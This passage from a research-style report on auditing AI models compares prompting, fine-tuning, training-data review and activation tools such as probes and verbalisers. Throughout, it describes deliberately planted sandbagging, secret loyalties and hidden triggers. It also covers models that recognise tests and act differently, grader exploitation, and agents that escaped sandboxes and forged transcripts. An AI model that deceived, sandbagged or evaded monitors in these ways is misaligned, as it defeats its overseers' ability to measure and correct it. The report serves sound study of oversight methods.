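With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all worked on text:

- In text completion (58.0%), the target continues a raw piece of text, outside the chat format in which it learned to be discreet.
- In user sampling (53.2%), the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- In prefilling (51.6%), the auditor writes the first words of the reply and the target has to carry on from them.

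In all three, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent used the same methods without that help, it did no better than with chat alone.

The researchers also tried five white-box tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions. The tools' usefulness depended on how the researchers had made the target model. They planted each behaviour with either fictional documents describing it or example conversations showing it. They then trained the target not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive replies or by a tougher method that also used its past confessions as examples of what not to do.

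| How the flaw got in | Training against confessing | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional documents | Imitation | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitation | Almost none (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Fictional documents | Tougher method | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Tougher method | Success falls by 3.8 points |

These averages slightly understate how well the better white-box tools did. One of the five, steering the target towards honesty, made results worse almost everywhere, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them. In the first row of the table, the agent scored about 11 points lower with this tool than with chat alone. The other four tools averaged roughly 51% in that row, still below the 86.6% that text completion reached on the same targets.

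Individual cases show a similar pattern. One target expressed scepticism towards AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. On an easier version of this target, the agent found the flaw in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, but prefilling and text completion each found it in 15. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped find this behaviour, but user sampling exposed it almost every time because the target kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

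A tool can also supply the right clue and still not help. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. A skilled human might have done better with the same clue, so AuditBench may understate how much activations can help an expert. The researchers also limited the autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens to activations from 50 generic prompts, and those activations may contain little trace of a flaw that appears only in rare contexts.

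#### The secret-keeping models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reached a similar result on a different kind of flaw. They trained three models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Two were based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One of these gave hints about a secret word, and the other tailored its advice to the user's gender. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions encoded in the prompt. A smaller model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of one tool.

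When the auditor's prompt asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the auditor's guesses in those two settings, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. The researchers suggest this is because a model can refuse a question without calling up the secret, so its activations at that moment don't contain the answer, which is a problem for auditing generally.

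They also corrected a flaw in their experiment. In an earlier draft, they had trained two of the models only on material related to the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations and made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the advantage vanished. Impressive white-box results on narrowly trained models therefore deserve some suspicion.

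Both groups of researchers classify prefilling and similar techniques as black-box methods because they involve only text. But users of a public chat window can't write the opening of the model's reply or turn off the chat format. These controls are closer to what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, and an auditor of a closed model would have to ask the vendor for them.

### Models that underperform on purpose

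Text was much less useful in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide a capability. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran the game at the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and described it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

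The red team had trained two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did so on nearly everything unless the prompt began with a password of otherwise unused symbols. Oak did so only on hacking challenges, and stopped when the tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them strange habits to attract suspicion, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages halfway through an argument.

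In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It had the weights and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It gave each honest model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of those honest models was a copy of the trusted reference model the team was using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing.

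The probes had been right about Cedar. Its deception scores were high across many tasks, at both a middle layer and the final one, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The blue team saw this but had sensible reasons at the time not to rely on it. Double negatives also triggered the probes, and an honest model had looked suspicious because the team compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. On Oak the probes didn't work at all, and the team's own checks indicated that it should ignore them. The activations therefore contained evidence that the transcripts lacked, but the auditors had no good way to know when to believe it.

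In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained four of the five models, each time on a single correct answer to a test task, and measured how much the model improved on the other tasks. It had no time to train the fifth, the padded copy. Cedar improved so sharply that the team raised its estimate that the model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also correctly cleared one honest model, but it abandoned its earlier correct verdict on Oak and ended with two correct verdicts out of five. It had no time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have revealed that it was sandbagging.

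Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the game, and one worked example was enough to restore the full ability of both sandbagging models. It doesn't require reading activations, and Charnock and colleagues' scheme allows it at AL2, one level below full activations. It doesn't reliably identify sandbagging, since one of the honest models also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. But an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not care why it had been underperforming.

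The game involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. The red team could train the models directly to sandbag, so they never had to reason about it in writing, which removed a clue that a real sandbagger might leave. But the rules also helped the blue team by barring the red team from training the models to defeat the probes, though a dishonest vendor might do so.

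### What training data and written reasoning add

Of the kinds of deeper access, training data has the most one-sided result in its favour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models at three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. This happened in about 70% of new conversations with such users. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants, and their word probabilities in ordinary conversations barely differed from those of the original models.

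Direct questions, prefilling, text completion and user sampling succeeded 0% of the time at all three sizes when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, and between 0 and 17% of the time when it did. Telling the auditor the triggering condition without the name made no difference. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better without the name. These are mostly the same methods that did so well in AuditBench, so their success there may depend on flaws that show up in a fairly wide range of situations.

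Then the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. It picked out the poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. An auditor with the training data could do the same without access to the model. Lamerton and Roger don't report testing probes or any other activation tool, so their result supports giving auditors more than black-box access but doesn't show that activations would have helped.

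Fine-tuning may help with hidden triggers as well as with sandbagging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out a hidden behaviour by training only some of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and the examples don't need to resemble the behaviour closely. The paper does not yet compare the method with other auditing methods.

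The games are least informative about whether activations are worth granting to an auditor who can read the raw chain of thought, which vendors already hand over. The results so far contain almost no evidence on this, because most of the model organisms came from models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer, and the red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to sandbag without needing to reason.

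### Flaws that nobody planted

A weakness of all these games is that the researchers created each flaw by narrow training, which leaves traces in the model's internals. If a model was trained to hint at the word "gold", for example, the concept may be active even when the prompt has nothing to do with gold, and an auditor can win by looking for whatever seems out of place. A flaw that develops in ordinary training may not leave such traces.

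In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd replies that open models gave to realistic prompts, most of them from real users' conversations, and had an AI agent edit each prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma-3-27B said that a short function called randomNum returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one reply out of 30.

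Experiments like this supplied the questions for a prediction test. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also make up to five calls to an activation tool. The researchers tested activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games.

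None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two main target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the target was a model that reasons before answering. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

On the randomNum question, the natural language autoencoder pointed to the right answer by describing the model as generating an integer "between min and max". Elsewhere, the tools misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. They usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

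Defenders of these tools often say that they are meant to suggest explanations, which an auditor can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which Anthropic's verbaliser had suggested an explanation, including the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit and an early Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They found that Opus could guess the cause in every case from a description of the behaviour alone. Guessing an answer is easier when someone has already found it, but the comparison still weakens the cases as evidence that the tool was necessary.

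The test may also understate the value of access to internals. It ruled out steering and patching because altering the model would have been too close to running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviours were also simple mistakes or odd choices whose causes anyone able to query the model could have found by editing the prompt. Auditors need internals most when no such edit is available, and the usual example is a model that detects that it is being tested.

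### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness biases behavioural tests, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a model recognises a share e of the test tasks. It misbehaves at rate r in tasks it takes to be real and at rate s in tasks it takes to be tests. The auditor then measures

e·s + (1 − e)·r

when the number that matters to users is close to r. Take the coding agent whose vendor says it misreports results in fewer than 1% of tasks. Let the true rate be 2%, and suppose that the agent is always honest when it recognises a test and that it recognises 80% of them. The auditor will measure a rate of about 0.4%. In 300 tests that is roughly one false report, well short of the seven needed to overturn the vendor's claim if the claim is presumed true. With 30,000 tests, the auditor would simply be more confident in the wrong number.

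How much this matters depends on e and on the gap between r and s. The gap is harder to measure, because researchers have to change how the model represents its situation without changing anything else. In the project with OpenAI, Apollo Research did this by editing o3's written reasoning. The deletions already described raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting passages about being in a test lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two experiments started from quite different rates, so their results can't be combined into one estimate. But in both, covert actions were less common when the reasoning included more about being in a test, which makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a side effect of deleting text.

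This is some of the best causal evidence that test awareness changes behaviour, and the researchers got it without using activations. They needed to read the raw chain of thought, edit it and let the model continue from the edited version. This requires more than black-box access, but a vendor could grant it without exposing the model's internals.

#### What vendors have found inside their own models

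Editing the reasoning works only for thoughts that the model writes down. The evidence on unwritten thoughts comes from vendors' tests of their own models, mainly Anthropic's. Apollo reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview knew it was being tested but didn't say so in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated this awareness in 0.8%.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, breaks these figures down further and shows that they describe single turns of a conversation. It lists no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, unclear signs in 9.4%, only internal awareness in 6.5%, only stated awareness in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. The problem looks much more serious when measured by whole transcripts, because the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of them.

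The breakdown also gives a rough check on the method. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, but the internal reading registered it in only 0.3% of turns, so it missed nearly three quarters of the stated cases. Anthropic may have taken the reading at a different point from where the model stated its awareness. Either way, the 6.5% could be an undercount, and auditors would be unwise to use the internal measure instead of reading the text.

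Anthropic's natural language autoencoders found signs of test awareness more often on other tests. In one that checks whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, their descriptions showed these signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, it was under 1%. That contrast makes the finding persuasive, since a tool that found test awareness indiscriminately would have flagged real conversations too. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a noise floor of about 4% on ordinary coding work, so false alarms would account for a quarter of the 16%.

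Later system cards suggest the trend is continuing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentions being in a test much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company says the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that during training, in coding exercises where the model had a good chance of tricking the grader, about 24% of episodes contained hidden awareness of the grading, almost none of it in the text. In 6% the model was actively exploiting it. The awareness led the model to hedge more and make more displays of openness when presenting its work, but did not change the code.

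Sometimes a model's written output is enough to show that a behavioural test is unreliable, without access to the model's internals. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, where Anthropic held back the full results of three extreme scenarios, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic judged the results unreliable because the model had openly recognised all three scenarios as tests.

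Anthropic has also suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and, according to Apollo, saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is the nearest white-box equivalent of the o3 experiment, and it works even on awareness that the model never wrote down. If the measured rate of misbehaviour rises when an auditor suppresses test awareness, the original rate was probably too low. Auditors cannot detect that underestimate from transcripts alone when the awareness is unwritten.

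System cards use activation tools for more than detecting test awareness. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic's verbaliser indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most such case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. They also note that a statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if it means that the model would not have bypassed permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and activation tools didn't help with such claims in their own test. They would treat these claims as suggestive until someone confirms them by experiment, though they still think the tools are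 worth using.

### What activations have added so far

The experiments support giving auditors more than black-box access, but much of the benefit came from access to things other than activations. An auditor negotiating with a vendor today would have good reason to ask first for control over the start of the reply and the chat format, the ability to fine-tune the model and edit its reasoning, and access to the training data. In at least one experiment, each of these matched or beat activation tools, or found a flaw that ordinary questioning missed.

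The results may not hold for future models. A model better at keeping secrets than these model organisms might resist prefilling, and a more capable agent might make better use of a sparse autoencoder than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. However, the bias from narrow training should have made the white-box tools look better than they are, and they still did worse in most of the direct comparisons.

The case for using activations is strongest for detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so, because the other methods depend on the model writing or doing something that gives it away. However, nobody has the true answers to check these readings against, and the vendor took nearly all of them on its own models. None of these experiments compared the findings of an outside auditor who had a leading closed model's activations with those of an equally skilled auditor who had the raw chain of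 thought, fine-tuning access and the same amount of time. That comparison would do more than another auditing game to settle whether Apollo is right.

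## How much confidence a finding from inside a model can justify

Suppose a probe gives one of a coding agent's reports a high score for lying, or a verbaliser's description of the agent's activations mentions a safety test. The auditor has to decide how strongly to state this finding in a report that customers and regulators will rely on. Cen and Alur doubted that such evidence could be as conclusive as a transcript. Later research mostly supports their doubt, but detecting something with these tools is much more useful to an auditor than detecting nothing.

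### What makes an internal signal evidence

An internal signal is good evidence for a safety claim if the tool measures what the auditor says it measures, the auditor knows how often the tool is wrong, and changing the signal changes the model's behaviour.

It is hard to show that a tool measures a belief, because nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less inclined to think it was in a test, then checked whether the verbaliser's readings moved the same way. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made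 a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This is decent evidence that the readings track the model's suspicion of being tested, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

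Error rates depend on both the tool and how it is used. In these experiments, a transcript counted as test-aware if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test, and that procedure had the noise floor of about 4% mentioned earlier. If false alarms occurred independently across tokens, reading 500 tokens per transcript would raise the noise floor to 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third. The real increase would probably be smaller, because both false alarms came from conversations about designing tests, but an auditor still couldn't reuse the 4% figure.

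The causal condition is the most demanding. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction representing test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Such steering can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents, so the comparison with a random direction matters.

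Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made that comparison in a simpler experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the verbaliser's description, and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random direction had less effect. Since the edit only swapped "reward" for "penalty", it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word from the description. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently doesn't occur through Anthropic's public interface, so an outside auditor with only the public product couldn't have repeated the experiment.

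To say that a transcript is probably deceptive, an auditor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this kind of signal for reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task by cheating. To explain why the model misbehaved, the auditor also needs causal evidence.

An auditor can easily misread a correct signal. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions of Opus's internal states mentioned deception, and a hasty auditor might have reported a plan to deceive the user. But these mentions appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer, not earlier, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that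 the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence a reply, indicated that Opus had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then gave its own answer more weight than the tool's. This is good evidence about where the 491 came from, but weaker evidence about why Opus didn't mention the 492.

### What a flag means and what silence means

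Even a probe with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Take an invented example in which 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive. A probe catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it produces 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. The share of flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

or about one in twelve. That is still a large gain over picking transcripts at random, where one in a thousand would be deceptive. The auditor can read 1,089 transcripts instead of 100,000 and expect to find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a transcript, though not to call it deceptive.

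Some real probes would do much worse. The probe in AgentDecept caught 18.9% of falsified transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. At those rates, about 19 of roughly 1,018 flags in this example would be right, which is less than 2%.

Of the 98,911 transcripts that the probe didn't flag, ten are deceptive, or about one in 9,900. The absence of a flag therefore cuts the chance that a given transcript is deceptive to about a tenth of what it was. But it doesn't show that the model never deceives, because ten deceptive transcripts remain and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If the probe flagged none of the 100,000 transcripts, the auditor should suspect a fault in the probe, since it would raise about 1,000 false alarms even on a perfectly honest model.

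All these figures depend on error rates measured on one model. Suppose the auditor uses the same probe on a second model, where it catches only 40% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Deceptive transcripts missed | 10 | 60 |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 999 | 2,997 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 1.3% |
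| Chance that an unflagged transcript is deceptive | 1 in 9,891 | 1 in 1,616 |

Flags are now right about one time in 76, and the absence of a flag barely changes the original estimate of one in a thousand. An auditor who didn't know the rates had changed would use the first model's rates and infer from 3,037 flags that about 2,300 transcripts were deceptive, when only 100 are. Even a small error in the false-alarm rate matters. A rate of 1.09% instead of 1% would produce 1,090 flags from an entirely honest model, one more than the first model produced with its 100 deceptive transcripts. The auditor therefore has to recalibrate the probe for each model and read the flagged transcripts instead of just counting them.

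#### When nobody knows what the tool misses

In a real audit, a probe's catch rate is much harder to measure than its false-alarm rate, because honest transcripts are plentiful but examples of a model's real deception are rare. Auditors usually have to rely on planted examples instead. If a probe caught all of 30 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a probe that catches 90.5% of cases has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row. That limit applies only to deception resembling the planted cases, and the probe might never respond to other kinds.

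The hidden-motive game described earlier shows that a tool can miss something that is present in the model. AI auditors could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data that had given the model its motive. They failed with one trained on data that left out the relevant documents, because it had never learned a clear feature for the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the motive with a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not with one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who had only the later layer would have found some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

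### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

The best-known argument on this point is in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Nanda responds to the view, which he once held, that people must look inside an AI to know whether it is safe. On this view, a sufficiently sophisticated deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

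Nanda thinks this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Models pack more concepts into their activations than there are separate dimensions to hold them, so the concepts overlap, and the best tools for separating them make errors. These problems would remain even if models could not deliberately disguise their thoughts. He also doubts that anyone can prove something is absent from a model by looking inside it. A researcher can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, they would need to know that they hadn't missed one. Nanda asks whether that would take an understanding of 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%.

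One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model could be enough, because people could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, where something might be hidden. Another answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. If that is right, the first reader's solution is a long way off.

In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." The transcript example has the same asymmetry, except that the auditor there knew the catch rate.

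Nanda's argument is mainly about superintelligence, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He says he is not that confident about how far the field can progress, especially if AI systems take over the research. For the powerful but less extreme systems that will come first, he considers interpretability one of several reasonable methods, though probably not the first he would choose. An auditor checking whether a coding agent misreports fewer than 1% of its tasks doesn't need anything close to 99.9% certainty about the whole model. But his argument would apply directly to an auditor who wanted to certify that a model had no hidden goals.

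### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers once hoped that sparse autoencoders would produce a dictionary of features covering most of what a model represents, which an auditor could search for anything worrying without knowing in advance what to look for. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team tested whether the autoencoders were useful for practical tasks, and found that simple linear probes were better at spotting harmful requests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the resulting post by Lewis Smith and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "negative results" and a decision to give autoencoder research lower priority.

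More recent work on a related method supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for individual neurons in open models that could detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

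A probe has an advantage in these comparisons because it is trained on labelled examples of the property it should detect, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary may split that property across several features or leave it out. Auditors can also use a separate batch of labelled examples to measure the probe's error rates. An autoencoder feature named "deception" has no known error rates until someone tests it on labelled examples, which they could also have used to train a probe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple and boring but effective.

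Autoencoders can still be useful for auditing despite these results, because they can point to problems that nobody thought to label, which probes can't do. In some cases in the auditing games, an autoencoder provided a good lead. Auditors need to confirm such leads by other means, but a well-tested probe can provide a number for the report.

Google DeepMind's team has since changed its priorities more broadly. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to work out a network's full mechanism, and towards problems where it could measure practical progress. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes them as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of large models acting as agents over long chains of thought. These are the behaviours auditors would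 most like to examine.

### Whether verbalisers invent content

Verbalisers describe activations in ordinary sentences. Many of these sentences are false, even though they seem to offer an auditor much more than a score. Anthropic ran its Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary text and had another model check its claims against that text. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that claims about the text's theme were true 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about a specific detail 24%.

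The false claims usually relate to the passage's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so they look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements. They also found that longer training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

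These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. There is no original to compare with a claim that the model suspects a trap or intends to mislead the user, so nobody can directly check whether such claims are more or less accurate than claims about the text.

#### Good reconstruction with false descriptions

*Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* points out that a verbaliser's training rewards good reconstruction but never directly penalises a false claim. The same post describes a test in which a language model wrote a description from the text alone, without seeing the activation, and the reconstruction was about as good. A convincing description might therefore be a guess from context that tells the auditor nothing new about the model's internal state.

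*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the reward more directly, on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, researchers normally show a verbaliser hundreds of thousands of guesses by Claude about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. Here they asked Claude for false guesses instead. After the main training, the resulting pair accounted for 68% of the variance in the activations, against 70% for a normally trained pair. But only 0.7% of the verbaliser's claims about the text were true. The figure for the normal verbaliser was 7.6%, down from 21% before the main training.

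A high reconstruction score is poor evidence that a verbaliser's descriptions are true. False descriptions may have scored well because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the part about the last word matters most for reconstruction.

A more encouraging result from the same experiments is that the verbaliser didn't simply keep repeating what it first learned. When the researchers had Claude fill its guesses with a love of ancient Carthage, the main training removed nearly all of it. The model was small and fairly old, and the researchers used only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had in its own version. Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims despite a somewhat lower reconstruction score. The 0.7% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often a leading vendor's tool is right, but it is a reason for an auditor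 to ask for accuracy tests as well as the reconstruction score.

Activation oracles answer typed questions, which creates a further problem because a question gives the oracle a cue around which to build a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10%. In a test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming, one oracle explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. An auditor who asks "Is the model hiding something?" should therefore also ask it about transcripts where the answer is known to be no, and report those results.

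### Whether training can hide an internal signal

Apollo and AVERI argue for access to activations partly on the grounds that training suppresses outputs more easily than internal representations. Shone and Dunlap found some evidence for this when they examined "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining the model's neurons helped reveal this, which testing its answers would have missed.

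A reader of Nanda's post gave another reason to expect the same pattern, which is that companies put far more effort into making a commercial chatbot's replies friendly than researchers put into the replies of a model organism. Behavioural methods may therefore look better in research than they would on real products, while internals, which have been under less pressure, may remain more faithful. The hypothesis is sensible, but the reader offered no test of it.

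AuditBench provides some evidence in the other direction. White-box tools no longer helped on average when models had received the tougher training against confessing, although that training targeted only what the models wrote. The training may also have changed the models' internals, or it may only have made it harder for the auditing agent to follow up a lead, and the success rates don't show which.

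The claim is weaker still if a vendor uses internal signals in training, because this can produce a model whose problems internal monitors miss, whether or not the vendor intends this. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), a commentator's essay on Anthropic's verbaliser, raises this worry about audits in particular. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats it as a practical concern, with a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

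Internals may therefore be more trustworthy than outputs mainly because vendors have trained them less directly. An auditor should ask whether the vendor used the same tool, or a similar one, while training the model. If so, the auditor can't assume that error rates measured on other models still apply, and a clean result deserves even less weight than usual. Auditors could also withhold some of their probes and test cases from the vendor so that it can't train the model to pass them.

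### Internal evidence as part of a larger case

The usual reply to these doubts, which Nanda himself makes, is that internal evidence doesn't have to stand alone. He wants interpretability used alongside other imperfect defences, where it can supply a "de-correlated signal", meaning one whose errors differ from those of the other methods.

In the transcript example, suppose a reviewer examines the 1,089 flagged transcripts, recognises 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones. The reviewer would then confirm 81 deceptive transcripts and about 10 honest ones, so 89% of the confirmed cases would be right, compared with 8% of the original flags. The number of missed cases would rise from 10 to 19, because the reviewer would miss nine that the probe caught. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. If logs full of failed software tests mislead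 both the probe and the reviewer, far more than 10 false alarms could survive.

OpenAI's internal monitoring follows a similar sequence. Activation probes come first, in what the company calls Layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. A probe in such a system can raise many false alarms and still be useful if it takes little compute to run and misses little.

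The transcript often contains the evidence needed to confirm a finding about the coding agent. Once a probe has flagged one of the agent's reports, the auditor can compare the report with the tool's output to see whether the agent misreported the result. The probe only locates the behaviour, which anyone can then check. This also answers much of Cen and Alur's concern, because the auditor doesn't have to convince anyone that the probe measures lying.

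Internal evidence can also help when the written record is unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry reports that METR, which investigated with another research group, found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The investigators worked mostly from those transcripts and could not query the main model involved. A log of activations would have given them a second record to compare with the transcripts, though nobody knows whether they could have interpreted it with the available tools.

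Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from fully explaining neural networks towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. That work includes monitors that read a model's activations directly, and Lindsey treats improving, evaluating and deploying them as urgent. The UK AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are "poorly understood".

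Lindsey considers this urgent because a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, auditors will depend more on internal tools and have less written reasoning to check them against.

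## Whether one auditor's tools work on every vendor's models

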